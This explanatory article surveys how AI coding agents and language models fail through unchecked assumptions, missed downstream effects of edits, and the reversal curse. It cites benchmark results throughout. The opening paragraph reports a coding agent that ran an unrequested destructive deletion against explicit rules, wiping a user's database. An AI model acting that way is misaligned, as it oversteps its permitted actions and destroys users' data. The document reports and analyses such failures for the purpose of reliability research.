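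According to Crane, the project's instructions prohibited guessing, and Cursor's prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. Both rules were in the agent's context, but neither stopped it. Crane initially had to use a three-month-old backup, but Railway later recovered all the data. Railway now delays deletions sent this way by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made on its website. Grigorev now keeps separate backups and runs Terraform commands himself. These measures limit the damage from a wrong assumption even if nobody notices it in time.

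### What training rewards

Agents run tests before nearly every submission but often skip a one-line command that would confirm where they are or what they are about to delete. Training may reward the first habit much more than the second. Developers often score practice tasks with tests, so an agent that runs tests gets better scores. Whether it pays to check an assumption depends on how often the assumption is wrong. If $q$ is that probability, $L$ is the loss from acting on a wrong assumption and $c$ is the cost of checking, a check is worthwhile when

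$$qL > c.$$

Suppose that an assumption is wrong in 1% of training tasks, a failed task loses 1 point, and a check uses time and tokens worth 0.02 points. Checking saves 0.01 points on average, less than it uses, so training would favour guessing. Now suppose the agent is working on a live system where a mistake does as much harm as 1,000 failed tasks. Checking would then save 10 points on average, 500 times what it uses, but the agent still has the habit of guessing it learned in training. These numbers are invented, and not every training method penalises extra steps. Without that penalty, training would encourage checking only slightly.

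Some evidence suggests that training can weaken a habit that the practice tasks never reward. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes training models on automatically built tasks that all required the model to change something. Afterwards, the two weaker models scored five to eight points lower on a test of recognising when no tool call is appropriate. The paper attributes the drop to training in which "nothing rewards declining".

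The same might be true of rechecking. If only the agent's own actions change anything in a practice task, an agent that never rechecks its surroundings loses little. This is conjecture, because neither *LegoEnv* nor the other studies described here compared tasks that change midway with tasks that stay the same.

Training a model directly on when to check can help, at least if the model is small. Cheng and colleagues trained models on human preferences about when to repeat an old look-up, and the models improved on scenarios they had not seen. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trained agents to act in line with what they believe. It also tested adding a step to the harness that rejects the agent's first answer and asks once whether the evidence settles the question. With this step in place, a small Qwen model answered 61.7% of questions correctly on one test set with the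 training and 50.9% without it.

Adding the check to trained agents raised their accuracy by 1.9% to 7.7% on that test set, but changed it by at most 2.8% on two others. Agents that took more steps did not necessarily check more. On one of the other two sets, the trained agents' last ten steps before answering added no new evidence in 65% of attempts.

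## Missing the effects of a change elsewhere in a project

An agent can check every assumption about the code it is editing and still break something elsewhere that depends on that code. This is a propagation failure, in which the agent doesn't carry a change through to everything it affects. The agent usually made that change itself, whereas when a user edits a file during a task, the agent has to notice someone else's change.

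### Dependencies as a graph

A project can be drawn as a graph, in which points called nodes stand for its parts and arrows called edges show which parts depend on which. A node can be a function, a setting, a test or a sentence in the documentation. An arrow from $u$ to $v$ means that $v$ relies on $u$. A change at $u$ can affect every node that the arrows lead to, directly or through other nodes:

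$$A(u) = \{\,v : \text{a path of arrows leads from } u \text{ to } v\,\}.$$

Usually only some of these nodes need to change. Let $D$ be the ones that do and $M$ the ones that the agent changes. Two measures describe how well the two sets match:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|D \cap M|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|D \cap M|}{|M|}.$$

Recall falls when the agent misses a node that needed a change, and precision falls when it changes nodes that did not need one. The project is consistent again only when recall reaches 100% and every change is correct. Even a small error rate per node makes this unlikely when many nodes depend on the change, as with the steps of a long task.

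Some dependencies are visible in the text, and others have to be inferred. Suppose an online shop keeps two settings in different files:

```python
DELIVERY_DAYS = 3        # in shipping.py
REFUND_AFTER_DAYS = 7    # in refunds.py
```

The shop automatically refunds any order that has not arrived after seven days. If a programmer renames `DELIVERY_DAYS`, a text search for the old name will find the places that use it. But if the shop switches to a slower carrier and the programmer changes `DELIVERY_DAYS` from 3 to 10, the shop will start refunding orders that are still on their way. The file `refunds.py` doesn't mention delivery times, so the programmer can't find the problem by searching and has to know why someone chose seven days.

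### Claims that no longer fit the numbers

Inferred dependencies are common in prose too. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tests whether language models can find them when revising a scientific manuscript. In one task, the model has to change the size of a dataset from 215 documents to 80. Another sentence, which describes the study as "spanning a few hundred items", then becomes false even though it never mentions the number 215.

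To know which sentences should change, Kruthof used a program to generate manuscripts from a graph of facts. GPT-5 mini then rephrased the sentences to sound more natural. The benchmark has 122 editing tasks with 1,907 dependent sentences. About two thirds of these repeat the number itself. Others use a standard label such as "medium-scale", a paraphrase from a fixed list, or free wording.

The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the five models, updated each kind of sentence correctly. The model edited the manuscript either directly or after writing a short plan.

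| Type of dependent sentence | Example | Number | Direct edit | Plan first |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeats the number | "across 215 paper-like documents" | 1,239 | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Standard label | "medium-scale" | 226 | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Listed paraphrase | "of intermediate scope" | 168 | 72.6% | 60.1% |
| Free wording | "neither tiny nor sprawling" | 274 | 70.1% | 51.5% |

Opus scored 70.5% on the two harder types combined, and the weakest model scored 14.8%. These scores also count a few sentences that the model should have removed. Opus removed 17 of them but got no credit. With credit, it would have scored about 74%. When Opus failed, it mostly returned the old sentence word for word, so it usually failed because it didn't recognise that the sentence needed to change, not because it chose the wrong new wording.

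Simple find-and-replace cannot solve any of the harder sentences, but it scored 75% on a second set of manuscripts that also included the easy ones. GPT-5 mini scored 90% on that set. A model can therefore have a good average over all dependent sentences while missing many of the inferred ones.

Planning before editing made Opus worse. After planning, it missed 39% of the free-wording sentences that it had updated correctly in a direct edit. GPT-5 mini showed the same pattern. One possible reason is that the model changes only the sentences listed in its plan, so it misses any that the plan omits. Kruthof also suggests that planning may make the model too cautious or that the plan may take up room in the context, but did not test which explanation is right.

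Such claims also occur in real papers. GPT-5 mini examined 199 recent papers on language benchmarks and datasets and found that 37% contained at least one description that depended on a number. The study did not measure how well models revise those papers, whose dependencies may be clearer or more obscure than those in the generated ones.

### Changes that span many files

In software, even visible dependencies can be hard to follow when there are many. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 170 refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, from 70 open-source projects in seven programming languages. The original developers changed an average of 11.5 source files per task. In the largest example, from NASA's flight software framework F Prime, 244 files had to switch to a new common file of definitions. The developers added and deleted only about two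 lines per file on average, so much of the work lay in covering every file.

The best system, GPT-5.2 in the OpenHands harness, completed 41.2% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 38.8% in the same harness. GPT-5.2 completed only 21.8% in a simpler harness, so the result depends heavily on the software around the model. All six models in the study are now well behind the best available models.

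Shi and colleagues examined the work of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 more closely. The agents changed about as many files as the developers had in small refactorings, but far fewer in large ones. In nine tasks out of ten, the agents changed at most about 10 files, while the developers changed at most about 20. The agents often found and edited the central files but did not make the same change in more distant callers, configuration files and test data. The tests then failed because those parts still relied on the old structure.

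A change that involves fewer files may still be complete, since an agent may find a more compact solution. But failed runs also took more steps than successful ones. In the runs that Shi and colleagues inspected, agents often repeated a cycle of editing, failing a test and reverting the edit without looking at more files.

Adding features to large systems is harder still, because the request may not name the code that has to change. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 proposals from 29 systems, such as one to replace the parser in CPython, the standard implementation of Python. Each proposal describes what a feature should do and why, but leaves much of the implementation to the developers. The systems average 2.4 million lines of code, and the developers changed an average of 65 files per proposal. The proposals name only 7.3% of the classes the developers changed, compared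 with 14% to 39% in six other coding benchmarks.

The researchers tested 28 combinations of a model and a harness. The two best, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and in mini-SWE-agent, each completed 14% of the tasks. Half of the combinations completed 2% or fewer.

To find out why, Peng and colleagues searched each failed run for signs of 24 kinds of error. A run could contain several, so they divided one unit of blame among them. If $c_i$ is the confidence in error $i$, its share is

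$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

For example, two errors with confidences of 1.0 and 0.6 get shares of 0.625 and 0.375. Failure to find all the relevant code accounted for about a third of the total blame, and editing errors for about 27%. Among failures to find code, the largest category for all 28 combinations was missing context from other modules of the system.

That unanimous result is less informative than it seems, because the rule behind the category applies when an agent edits some of the files that the developers changed but not others. With 65 files to change, almost any unfinished attempt would qualify, even if the agent had read the files it didn't edit. Failure to find code also received the most blame in only 19 of the 28 combinations, while editing errors received the most in the other nine.

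A separate experiment gives better evidence that finding the right places matters. Peng and colleagues added a list of files and a description of the program's interfaces, both taken from the developers' solution.

| Agent | Proposal only | With files and interfaces |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

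The improvement is large, but knowing where to look cannot explain all of it, because the interface descriptions also specified part of the design. Even with this help, the best agent failed on two thirds of the tasks.

### Adding a feature without breaking the others

A project also has to keep working as its requirements grow. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) created 61 tasks in which a user adds requirements in stages and each new request builds on the agent's earlier code. In one task, the agent first adds a menu for creating connected shapes to the drawing program Excalidraw. The user then asks for the connecting lines to adjust when someone drags a shape. After each stage, automatic tests check every requirement so far and the program's original functions.

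Twelve models worked in Claude Code under three conditions. They completed 40.3% of the tasks on average when they got every requirement at the start, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 72.1% when the user reported failures. The agents had more turns to work in the staged conditions, so the higher scores do not show that gradual requests are easier in themselves.

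When the newest request contained information the agents could not have known earlier, they implemented it correctly on the first attempt 77.3% of the time. But 11.4% of the requirements that had been working failed a later check. When a user reported a failure and the agent fixed it, at least one other requirement was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. Only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first became fully correct within two rounds of repair.

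Feng and colleagues then compared the tasks that no model completed with those that at least one did. They attributed 32.4% of failures in the first group to inconsistent shared state, compared with 2.6% in the second. State is the information a program keeps while it runs, and it often has to be consistent across several parts of the program. If a drawing program stores a shape's position in one place and the end of its connecting line in another, dragging the shape has to update both. If an agent changes only the code for the shape, the line will stay where it was when the shape moves.

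This large difference comes from few tasks. Four of the models together completed 51 of the 61 tasks, so the unsolved group contains at most ten. Three or four tasks with the same design problem could produce the 32.4%. The result suggests that shared state can cause every current model to fail, but it is a poor estimate of how often this happens in ordinary projects.

### Why agents miss the dependent parts

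An agent may never see a part of the project that depends on the change, may see it without connecting it to the change, or may handle it correctly and later undo the work. The studies contain evidence for all three.

Agents working in large systems leave some of the relevant code unread. In LoLBench, they opened 46% to 86% of the existing files that the developers had changed, depending on the model and harness. Only 16% to 36% of the files they opened were ones the developers had changed, so they were not saving effort by reading selectively.

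But reading more files would not solve the whole problem. The most thorough agent opened 86% of the relevant files, but no agent edited more than 65%, excluding one combination that often ran out of time. That agent therefore probably opened at least a fifth of the relevant files without editing them. Some of those files may not have needed a change under the agent's own design.

EditPropBench more clearly separates reading a sentence from recognizing that an edit affects it. The model had the whole manuscript in its context, including the sentence about "a few hundred items", so missing information cannot explain why it often left such sentences unchanged. It could carry out the edit when the connection was explicit, since it updated nearly every sentence that repeated the number.

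In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how agents lose work they have already done. They compared 16,758 runs by seven models with the developers' fixes and sorted the failures by how far the agent had got. The table shows the results for GPT-5 in one harness on two collections of software tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python projects, while PolyBench Verified covers four languages.

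| Where the failed run fell short | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Did not open the right files | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Opened the files but did not read the right functions | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Read the functions but edited elsewhere | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Edited the right functions incorrectly | 68.1% | 31.2% |

On SWE-bench, GPT-5 usually reached the right code. The other four stronger models did similarly, with 65% to 69% of their failures in the last row. On PolyBench, however, 60% of GPT-5's failures came before it had read the right functions, so the importance of finding the right code depends heavily on the tasks. The fixes in Kim and colleagues' study changed an average of only 1.4 files and 2.1 functions, so most of them required few changes elsewhere in the code compared with the tasks in ProMax or LoLBench.

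The categories also hide some incomplete changes. An agent counted as having edited the right functions if it edited at least half of them, so it could change one of two functions, miss the other and still appear in the last row. Such cases can't account for most of the row, however, because the five stronger models still had at least 53% of their SWE-bench failures there when Kim and colleagues raised the threshold to 70%.

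Kim and colleagues then looked at 914 SWE-bench failures in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 39.7% of them, the agent reached the right code and then abandoned or damaged its own progress, which they call coherence collapse. In most of these runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remained in the final version. In another 97 runs, about a tenth of the 914, the agent made an edit close to the correct fix partway through and later overwrote it.

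In five of those 97 runs, the intermediate edit was identical to the developers' fix, and all five edits passed the full tests when the researchers submitted them separately. Kim and colleagues propose that the harness save an edit once it passes the tests, so that the agent cannot lose it. In real use, however, the harness would have to identify correct edits without the hidden tests that the researchers used.

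Coherence collapse accounted for 22% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 64% in the longest. That alone does not show that agents forget more as the context grows, because hard tasks lead to both longer runs and more failed edits, and a run needs at least three edits to count as coherence collapse. How often agents overwrote nearly correct edits had no relationship with run length (a correlation of 0.001), so long transcripts do not explain at least this form of lost work.

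These explanations call for different remedies. Better search can help an agent that has not seen the dependent code, and saved versions can help one that overwrites its own work. Neither helps an agent notice that a sentence or setting already in its context has become wrong. Unread code is probably a major cause of missed effects in large systems, but the EditPropBench results show that many inferred dependencies would remain unfixed even if the agent had all the text.

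### What searches and tests can find

Programmers have long used tools such as compilers to trace dependencies. A compiler translates code into a form a computer can run, and reports many calls to functions that no longer exist. In ProMax, GPT-5.2 did not consistently complete more refactoring tasks in languages with such checks. It completed 75% of the tasks in C and 55% in Rust, but only 19% in Java and 26% in Go, compared with 48% in Python, which has no such check by default. Each language has only 20 to 29 tasks, and their difficulty may differ.

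Tests can also become outdated when the code they depend on changes. In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 314 real changes to ten Java projects, without the developers' accompanying test changes. The agents had to find the tests that needed updating and add any that were missing.

In one change to jsoup, a library that reads and writes web pages, the developers altered 12 lines of code that control line breaks and indentation. Three existing tests then failed, two of them in another part of the project. A fourth test, `unwrap`, still passed because it removed all line breaks before comparing the output with the expected result. It could no longer check the formatting properly, so the developers rewrote it. They also added a test for the changed behaviour.

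Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, the last running Claude Sonnet 4.6, all repaired the three failing tests, but none changed `unwrap`. Codex found the two failures in the other part of the project only when it ran the full set of tests. Running all the tests works as long as something fails, but a test that passes for the wrong reason gives the agent no signal to investigate.

The results for all 314 changes follow the same pattern. The table shows averages for seven combinations of model and harness. The agents got credit for a missing test if they added any test to a file where the developers had added one.

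| What the change did to the tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Made an existing test fail | 53% | 68% |
| Left an outdated test passing | 31% | 42% |
| Created a need for a new test | 64% | 45% |

The seven combinations had very similar overall scores, so the choice among these models mattered little. The study used models from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. The low precision should be read with some caution, because the study used the developers' own changes as the reference, and a developer may overlook an outdated test that an agent rightly updates. But agents did tend to change too much, averaging 3.6 tests when the developers had changed only one.

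Shang and colleagues compared the agents with a simple dependency tool. It listed every test that directly used a changed class and called a changed function. The tool found 66% of the affected tests, more than any agent did, and 59% of the outdated tests that still passed. But its precision was only 2%. It produced over 39,000 false alarms, or about 125 per change, too many for a developer to check by hand.

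The tool also missed a third of the affected tests, because it followed only direct connections. A test can depend on a function through several other functions, or through data that both use. Following longer chains would find more of these tests but produce even more false alarms. Shang and colleagues suggest using such a tool to list candidates and a language model to judge them, but they did not test the combination.

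New tests can miss a problem if they cover the wrong part of the program. In 75.3% of the failed runs in Feng and colleagues' study, the agent either did not check what the user would actually do or checked a substitute for it. For example, an agent's test might show that an internal function for merging data works, while the service that users call still runs the old code. A test that starts from the user's action can reveal this, as well as mismatches between parts of the program that each work alone.

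In the shop example, a dependency tool would not connect the refund setting with the delivery time, and separate tests of the two files would still pass. A test that follows an order through ten days of delivery would expose the premature refund. Programmers can also write the connection into the code:

```python
REFUND_AFTER_DAYS = DELIVERY_DAYS + 4
```

The refund period now changes automatically with the delivery time, and a search for `DELIVERY_DAYS` finds both. This works only for connections that someone has noticed, and it cannot update a sentence on the shop's website that promises delivery "within the week".

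## Using a fact in a form or field other than the one it was learned in

A model can also miss the consequences of something it learned in training. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" may correctly answer "Who did Plato teach?" but fail at "Who taught Aristotle?" Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. The model easily answers both questions if the sentence is in its context. Researchers usually study the reversal curse with invented facts, because people have already written well-known facts like this one in both orders.

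The failure resembles an agent editing one part of a project without updating the other parts that the edit affects. It is not a knowledge conflict, because nothing in the context contradicts what the model learned in training.

### Why training practises one direction

In next-token training, the model predicts each token only from those before it. If each word is one token, its probability for the sentence about Plato is

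$$P(\text{Plato}) \times P(\text{taught} \mid \text{Plato}) \times P(\text{Aristotle} \mid \text{Plato taught}).$$

Training on the sentence raises the last factor, so "Aristotle" becomes more likely after "Plato taught". Answering the reverse question requires a high probability for "Plato" after text that mentions Aristotle, which none of the three factors measures. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), part of the explanation is that training on the forward sentence does not directly reinforce the reverse prediction.

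When the sentence is in the context, the model does not need a stored link between the names. It has already read both names by the time it reaches the question, so attention can find the sentence about Aristotle and copy the other name. Training on a second text, such as "Aristotle was a pupil of Plato", would give the model practice in the missing direction. The problem therefore matters most for facts that people rarely write in more than one order.

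### Early results

Lukas Berglund and colleagues first reported the reversal curse in 2023. A researcher from the same group describes the experiments in the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*. The group fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could then answer a question about who Barrington was, but not one about who had directed the film.

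The group also found that, on average, models from 330 million to 175 billion parameters assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. Longer training and other kinds of content made no difference.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) studied other uses of memorised facts. They trained models on invented biographies until the models could state everyone's month of birth. They then used 25,000 examples to fine-tune the models to answer whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. The models still failed on people outside those examples unless the models wrote out the month first. GPT-4 had the same difficulty with real people.

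| Question about a real person | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---:|
| What is their date of birth? | 99% |
| Were they born in an even month? | 50.7% |
| Which of two people was born earlier, if both were born in 1900–1910? | 52.3% |
| Which was born earlier, if both were born in 1900–1950? | 71.1% |
| Who was born on this date in this city and had this occupation? | 42% |

Guessing would give about 50% on the middle three questions. GPT-4 could answer such questions when it first wrote out the dates, so it had the facts and could compare them. People also find some facts harder to recall in reverse, but Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 did poorly on some reversals that many people would find easy. It gave the next line of a famous Chinese poem 66.5% of the time, but the previous line only 7.3%.

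In October 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B still failed on examples of these questions. All these models are now old, and none is a reasoning model, but the results are still evidence of what a model can do with its weights in a single step.

### Latent learning

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) treats the reversal curse as one case of a broader limitation. Latent learning means acquiring information that the training task did not require but that a later task could use. The idea comes from rat maze experiments that began in 1929. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed. When the researchers put them back in the maze hungry, they rushed to the food, so they must have learned where it was when they didn't need it.

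Lampinen and colleagues describe the difference more formally. Let $x$ be a text, $t$ a question about it and $f(x, t)$ the correct answer, and suppose the model trains on all three together. Let $t'$ be another question that $x$ could answer, and $x'$ a context that does not contain $x$. They predict the following results.

| Question | With $x$ in the context | With only $x'$ |
|---|---|---|
| $t$: "Who did Plato teach?" | Succeeds | Succeeds |
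| $t'$: "Who taught Aristotle?" | Succeeds | Usually fails |

The three successes rule out simpler explanations. The model has learned the sentence, since it can answer $t$ without the sentence in its context. It can also reverse a relation, since it answers $t'$ when the sentence is in its context.

To test the prediction, Lampinen and colleagues trained small models from scratch. One dataset had 20 relations between 1,000 invented entities, and each relation had a reverse. For example, the reverse of "contains" was "is a subset of". The training data included 20,000 facts in the forward direction and the reversals of 19,800 of them. Since 99% of the facts appeared in both directions, the model had ample opportunity to learn that these relations can be reversed. It scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals.

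Another test used 4,096 codebooks, each of which replaces 40 symbols with others, like a cipher. For some codebooks, the training texts listed every replacement but never used some of them to encode a message. The model could recite these codebooks, and could encode messages with them when the list was in its context. Without the list, it almost always failed on the replacements that the training texts had listed but never used.

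A third experiment recreated the mazes. Each maze contained 20 objects, and the agent trained to reach 15 of them. It passed the other five many times but never had to go to them, and it was much worse at finding them later.

Models did better when they could rely on association. In a dataset about categories, a model could guess that eagles have wings because it had learned that other birds do. It also did fairly well on reversals when it had such cues. Its scores fell when Lampinen and colleagues chose questions and wrong answers that made the cues less useful.

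### Bringing past examples back into the context

Models use information more flexibly when it is in their context than when they learned it in training, so Lampinen and colleagues propose retrieving relevant training examples when a new task arrives. In most of their tests, they gave the model three to seven examples, including at least one relevant one and some irrelevant ones. With these examples, it did very well on the missing reversals and the unused code replacements. In the mazes it improved but still did far worse than on the objects it had trained to reach.

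The model also had to learn how to use the retrieved text. The reversal dataset normally included some texts that stated a fact and its reverse together. Without those texts, retrieval raised accuracy on the missing reversals to only about 12%. A similar change to the codebook data left accuracy at about 6%.

The researchers selected the relevant examples themselves, so these results show what perfect retrieval could achieve. A real system has to find the right example among everything the model has seen. Memory systems often fail at this even with far fewer records. For example, LightMem ranked a user's old city above the new one.

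### Reasoning before the answer

A model can also put facts into its context by writing them down as it reasons. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts. They then used reinforcement learning, which favours attempts that end in a correct answer, to train it to recall and combine those facts in writing before answering.

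This worked well when the answer followed from several facts. For example, a model that has learned that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded can write down both facts and conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. On such questions, the trained model did about as well as a model with the whole dataset in its context. The reasoning training also helped with a second set of facts that it had not covered. The researchers also tried adding inferred statements to the training data, but this helped only on the dataset they had generated the statements for.

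Strict reversals, which have no such chain of facts, remained difficult. In this test, the model had learned to describe celebrities given their names, and then had to name them given their descriptions. Fine-tuning alone failed completely, even with 16 attempts per question. Reasoning helped, but accuracy stayed well below the model's accuracy with the facts in context.

In one successful answer, the model got around the problem by going through the celebrities it could remember. It had been asked to name the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It recalled that Tessa Montgomery was a hoverboard racer, rejected her and moved on to the next name. Each check went from name to description, the direction the model had practised.

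The method works only if the model generates the right name and recalls the description correctly. The dataset had only 120 names, and the researchers had trained the model to produce names from this list at random. To answer a question about one of millions of real people, the model would need another clue to narrow the search.

### Changing the training data

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found that a small change to the training data can teach a model to reverse facts. They fine-tuned a version of Llama with about one billion parameters on 100 randomly paired couples. If Alice is married to Bob, the training questions and answers were:

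- "The name of Alice's husband is?" Bob. The data repeats this one six times.
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?" Alice.
- "The name of Bob is?" Bob.

The test question, "The wife of Bob is?", does not appear in the training data. The model scored near zero with only the forward fact and nearly 50% with all three kinds of question.

Ma and colleagues also prove that a model with one layer can learn to reverse facts this way. A simplified case with one couple gives the idea. Arrange the strength of each link in a matrix, with a column for the person in the question and a row for the person in the answer, in the order Alice, Bob:

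$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The lower-left entry is the forward fact, from Alice to Bob. The two diagonal entries come from the questions that lead back to the same person. The remaining entry $x$ is the reverse link, which the model was not trained on.

Many matrices fit the training data, and training in this simple model favours those with a small nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's overall size and complexity. For this matrix, the norm is

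$$\sqrt{3 + x^2 + 2\,|1 - x|}.$$

The norm is about 2.24 when $x = 0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 when $x = 1$, so training tends to fill in the reverse link. Without the diagonal entries, the norm is smallest when $x = 0$, and the model learns nothing about the reverse link. The full proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband".

The recipe was fragile in the larger model. When the researchers used the simpler wording "The name of Alice is?", the model never learned to reverse the facts. It scored nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long. Accuracy also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights toward zero during training. The main experiments used the weight decay that gave the best reversal score, so 50% is probably somewhat high.

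### One fact or two

Other methods hide words in a sentence and train the model to fill them in. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares two versions. In the first, the model can use the words on both sides of a gap. In the second, an ordinary left-to-right model is given the sentence with a gap in it and must produce the complete sentence. The table shows how often each model answered reversed questions correctly. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored near zero on all of them.

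| Test facts | Both sides visible | Copy with a gap first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple relations | 100% | 99.5% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% |

The researchers then repeated the training but never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for. Accuracy fell to 0% in every case. To answer "Who directed the film?", the model had to practise producing the director's name when the film's title was already visible, and these methods supply that practice in another form.

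The model also seemed to store the two directions separately. Its hidden states for the forward and reverse questions were far apart, though they should be similar if it held a single fact that it could use in either direction. In the left-to-right model, a probe could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from a pair of unrelated facts. The probe could detect only linear patterns, so a more complex link might still exist. But the results suggest that a model can pass a reversal test by learning twice as many facts, without becoming better at using what it knows in new ways.

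### How far consequences spread

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) found that a model's ability to draw consequences from facts depends heavily on how the training text presents them. They fine-tuned models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on the relationships of 512 renamed people from Wikidata, a public database. One version of the text named everyone, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left out the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions also included single facts, such as who Dana's parent is.

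The researchers then asked about facts that the text implied but did not state. When the text named everyone, the models were right about 1% of the time, both at turning "successor" into "predecessor" and at working out grandparents. When the text left out the middle person, they scored 45% on predecessors and 73% on grandparents. This is probably because the model can predict "Vera" from "Ines" alone when everyone is named, but has to connect two facts internally when the middle person is missing.

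The grandparent score overstates the effect, because "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" almost states the answer. In a similar test with a small model and artificial data, removing such sentences lowered accuracy from 92% to 50%. The models didn't learn to turn "parent" into "child" from either version of the text, perhaps because a parent can have several children. In artificial family trees, a small model scored 99% when every parent had one child, but only 63% when each had a 10% chance of a second.

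Detkov and Thomson also measured how accuracy changes with the number of steps. They trained small models on an artificial world in which moving forward and then right leads to the same place as moving right and then forward. A model that knows three of these four moves can work out the fourth, though sometimes it first has to work out one of the three.

Models that practised two moves at a time got 95% of one-step conclusions right, 49% of two-step conclusions, 15% of three-step conclusions and 5% of four-step conclusions. Practising four moves at a time raised accuracy on two-step conclusions to 95%, but conclusions that needed many more steps remained difficult. These models had to answer without writing out the steps.

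### Whether the limit is inherent

Allen-Zhu and Li describe these weaknesses as inherent to language models. In their experiments, models could not identify a person from details about them with any training method, amount of data or model size, unless the data already stated the facts in reverse. Chaudhry and colleagues suspect the cause is a combination of next-token training and the transformer, the attention-based design that most language models use.

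Ma and colleagues dispute this. Their transformer was trained by next-token prediction and never saw the reversed facts, yet it answered almost half of the questions. Detkov and Thomson's results also count against blaming the transformer, because several quite different kinds of model failed in their artificial worlds with one form of training and succeeded with another.

The strongest version of the claim is therefore wrong, at least for short names in a small model. Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls to 0% does not contradict this, because Ma and colleagues' recipe also makes "Alice" an answer, though never to a question about Bob. All the evidence fits a weaker claim, that text stating a fact in only one order usually does little to teach a model the other order. Nobody in these studies trained a large model from scratch with such a recipe, so it is unclear how much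 it would help at that scale.

### Facts learned in another language

Two languages are convenient for testing transfer between fields, because researchers can state exactly the same fact in both. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) added 2,048 invented facts to the training data of models that learned two languages. One was that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language.

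They then estimated how much each appearance helped. If $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of appearances in languages $A$ and $B$, they fitted the accuracy on questions in language $A$ as

$$\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B.$$

The ratio $\beta_B / \beta_A$ measures how much reading a fact in the other language helps, relative to reading it in the language of the question. In a model with 360 million parameters trained on English and Arabic, the average ratio was 0.9%, so a fact would have to appear about 110 times in the other language to help as much as one appearance in the language of the question. For English and Russian the ratio was 1.9%, and in a model with 7 billion parameters it was 5.9%.

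Transfer can fail even between languages with the same grammar and alphabet. Gaber and colleagues made an exact copy of English in which every token had a different number, and trained a model on both versions. They found that even with 7 billion parameters, the model learned the two versions separately, with no transfer between them.

Transfer appeared when the two versions shared enough of their token vectors. The ratio was 8.6% when they shared 20% of each vector and 82.7% when they shared half. The researchers also gave each pair of tokens identical vectors at the start and let them change during training. The ratio was then 78.6%, so training had partly undone the connection.

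This suggested that, for real languages, it might help to replace each Arabic word with its English dictionary equivalent before the model reads it. Doing so raised the ratio from 0.9% to 12.6%, but reading a fact in the other language was still worth only about an eighth as much as reading it in the same language.

Real facts are harder to study, because a model may have read them in both languages. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small English model further on Persian text. They chose 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, and removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of them. The model then had to fill a gap in a Persian sentence by choosing from five candidates, such as five cities.

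Most of the facts the model learned in English did not transfer. Facts about Persian people and places transferred least, probably because they are much rarer in English text. Less careful tests can overestimate transfer. Transfer looked much better when the wrong answers were random, since a model can often guess that someone with a Persian name was born in Iran. Removing only the sentences that mentioned both Einstein and Princeton also left useful hints in the rest of the text.

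Both studies used small models, and the higher ratio at 7 billion parameters suggests that size helps. Models can also learn well-known facts separately in each language, so the limitation is likely to matter most for local facts that people write about in only one language.

### Skills that depend on the surrounding text

A model can also learn a skill that works only in familiar contexts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small models to evaluate expressions such as `add(square(double(2)), 1)`, keeping only the last digit. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model could see all the working so far, while the other could see only the current subtask and the answers to any smaller tasks within it.

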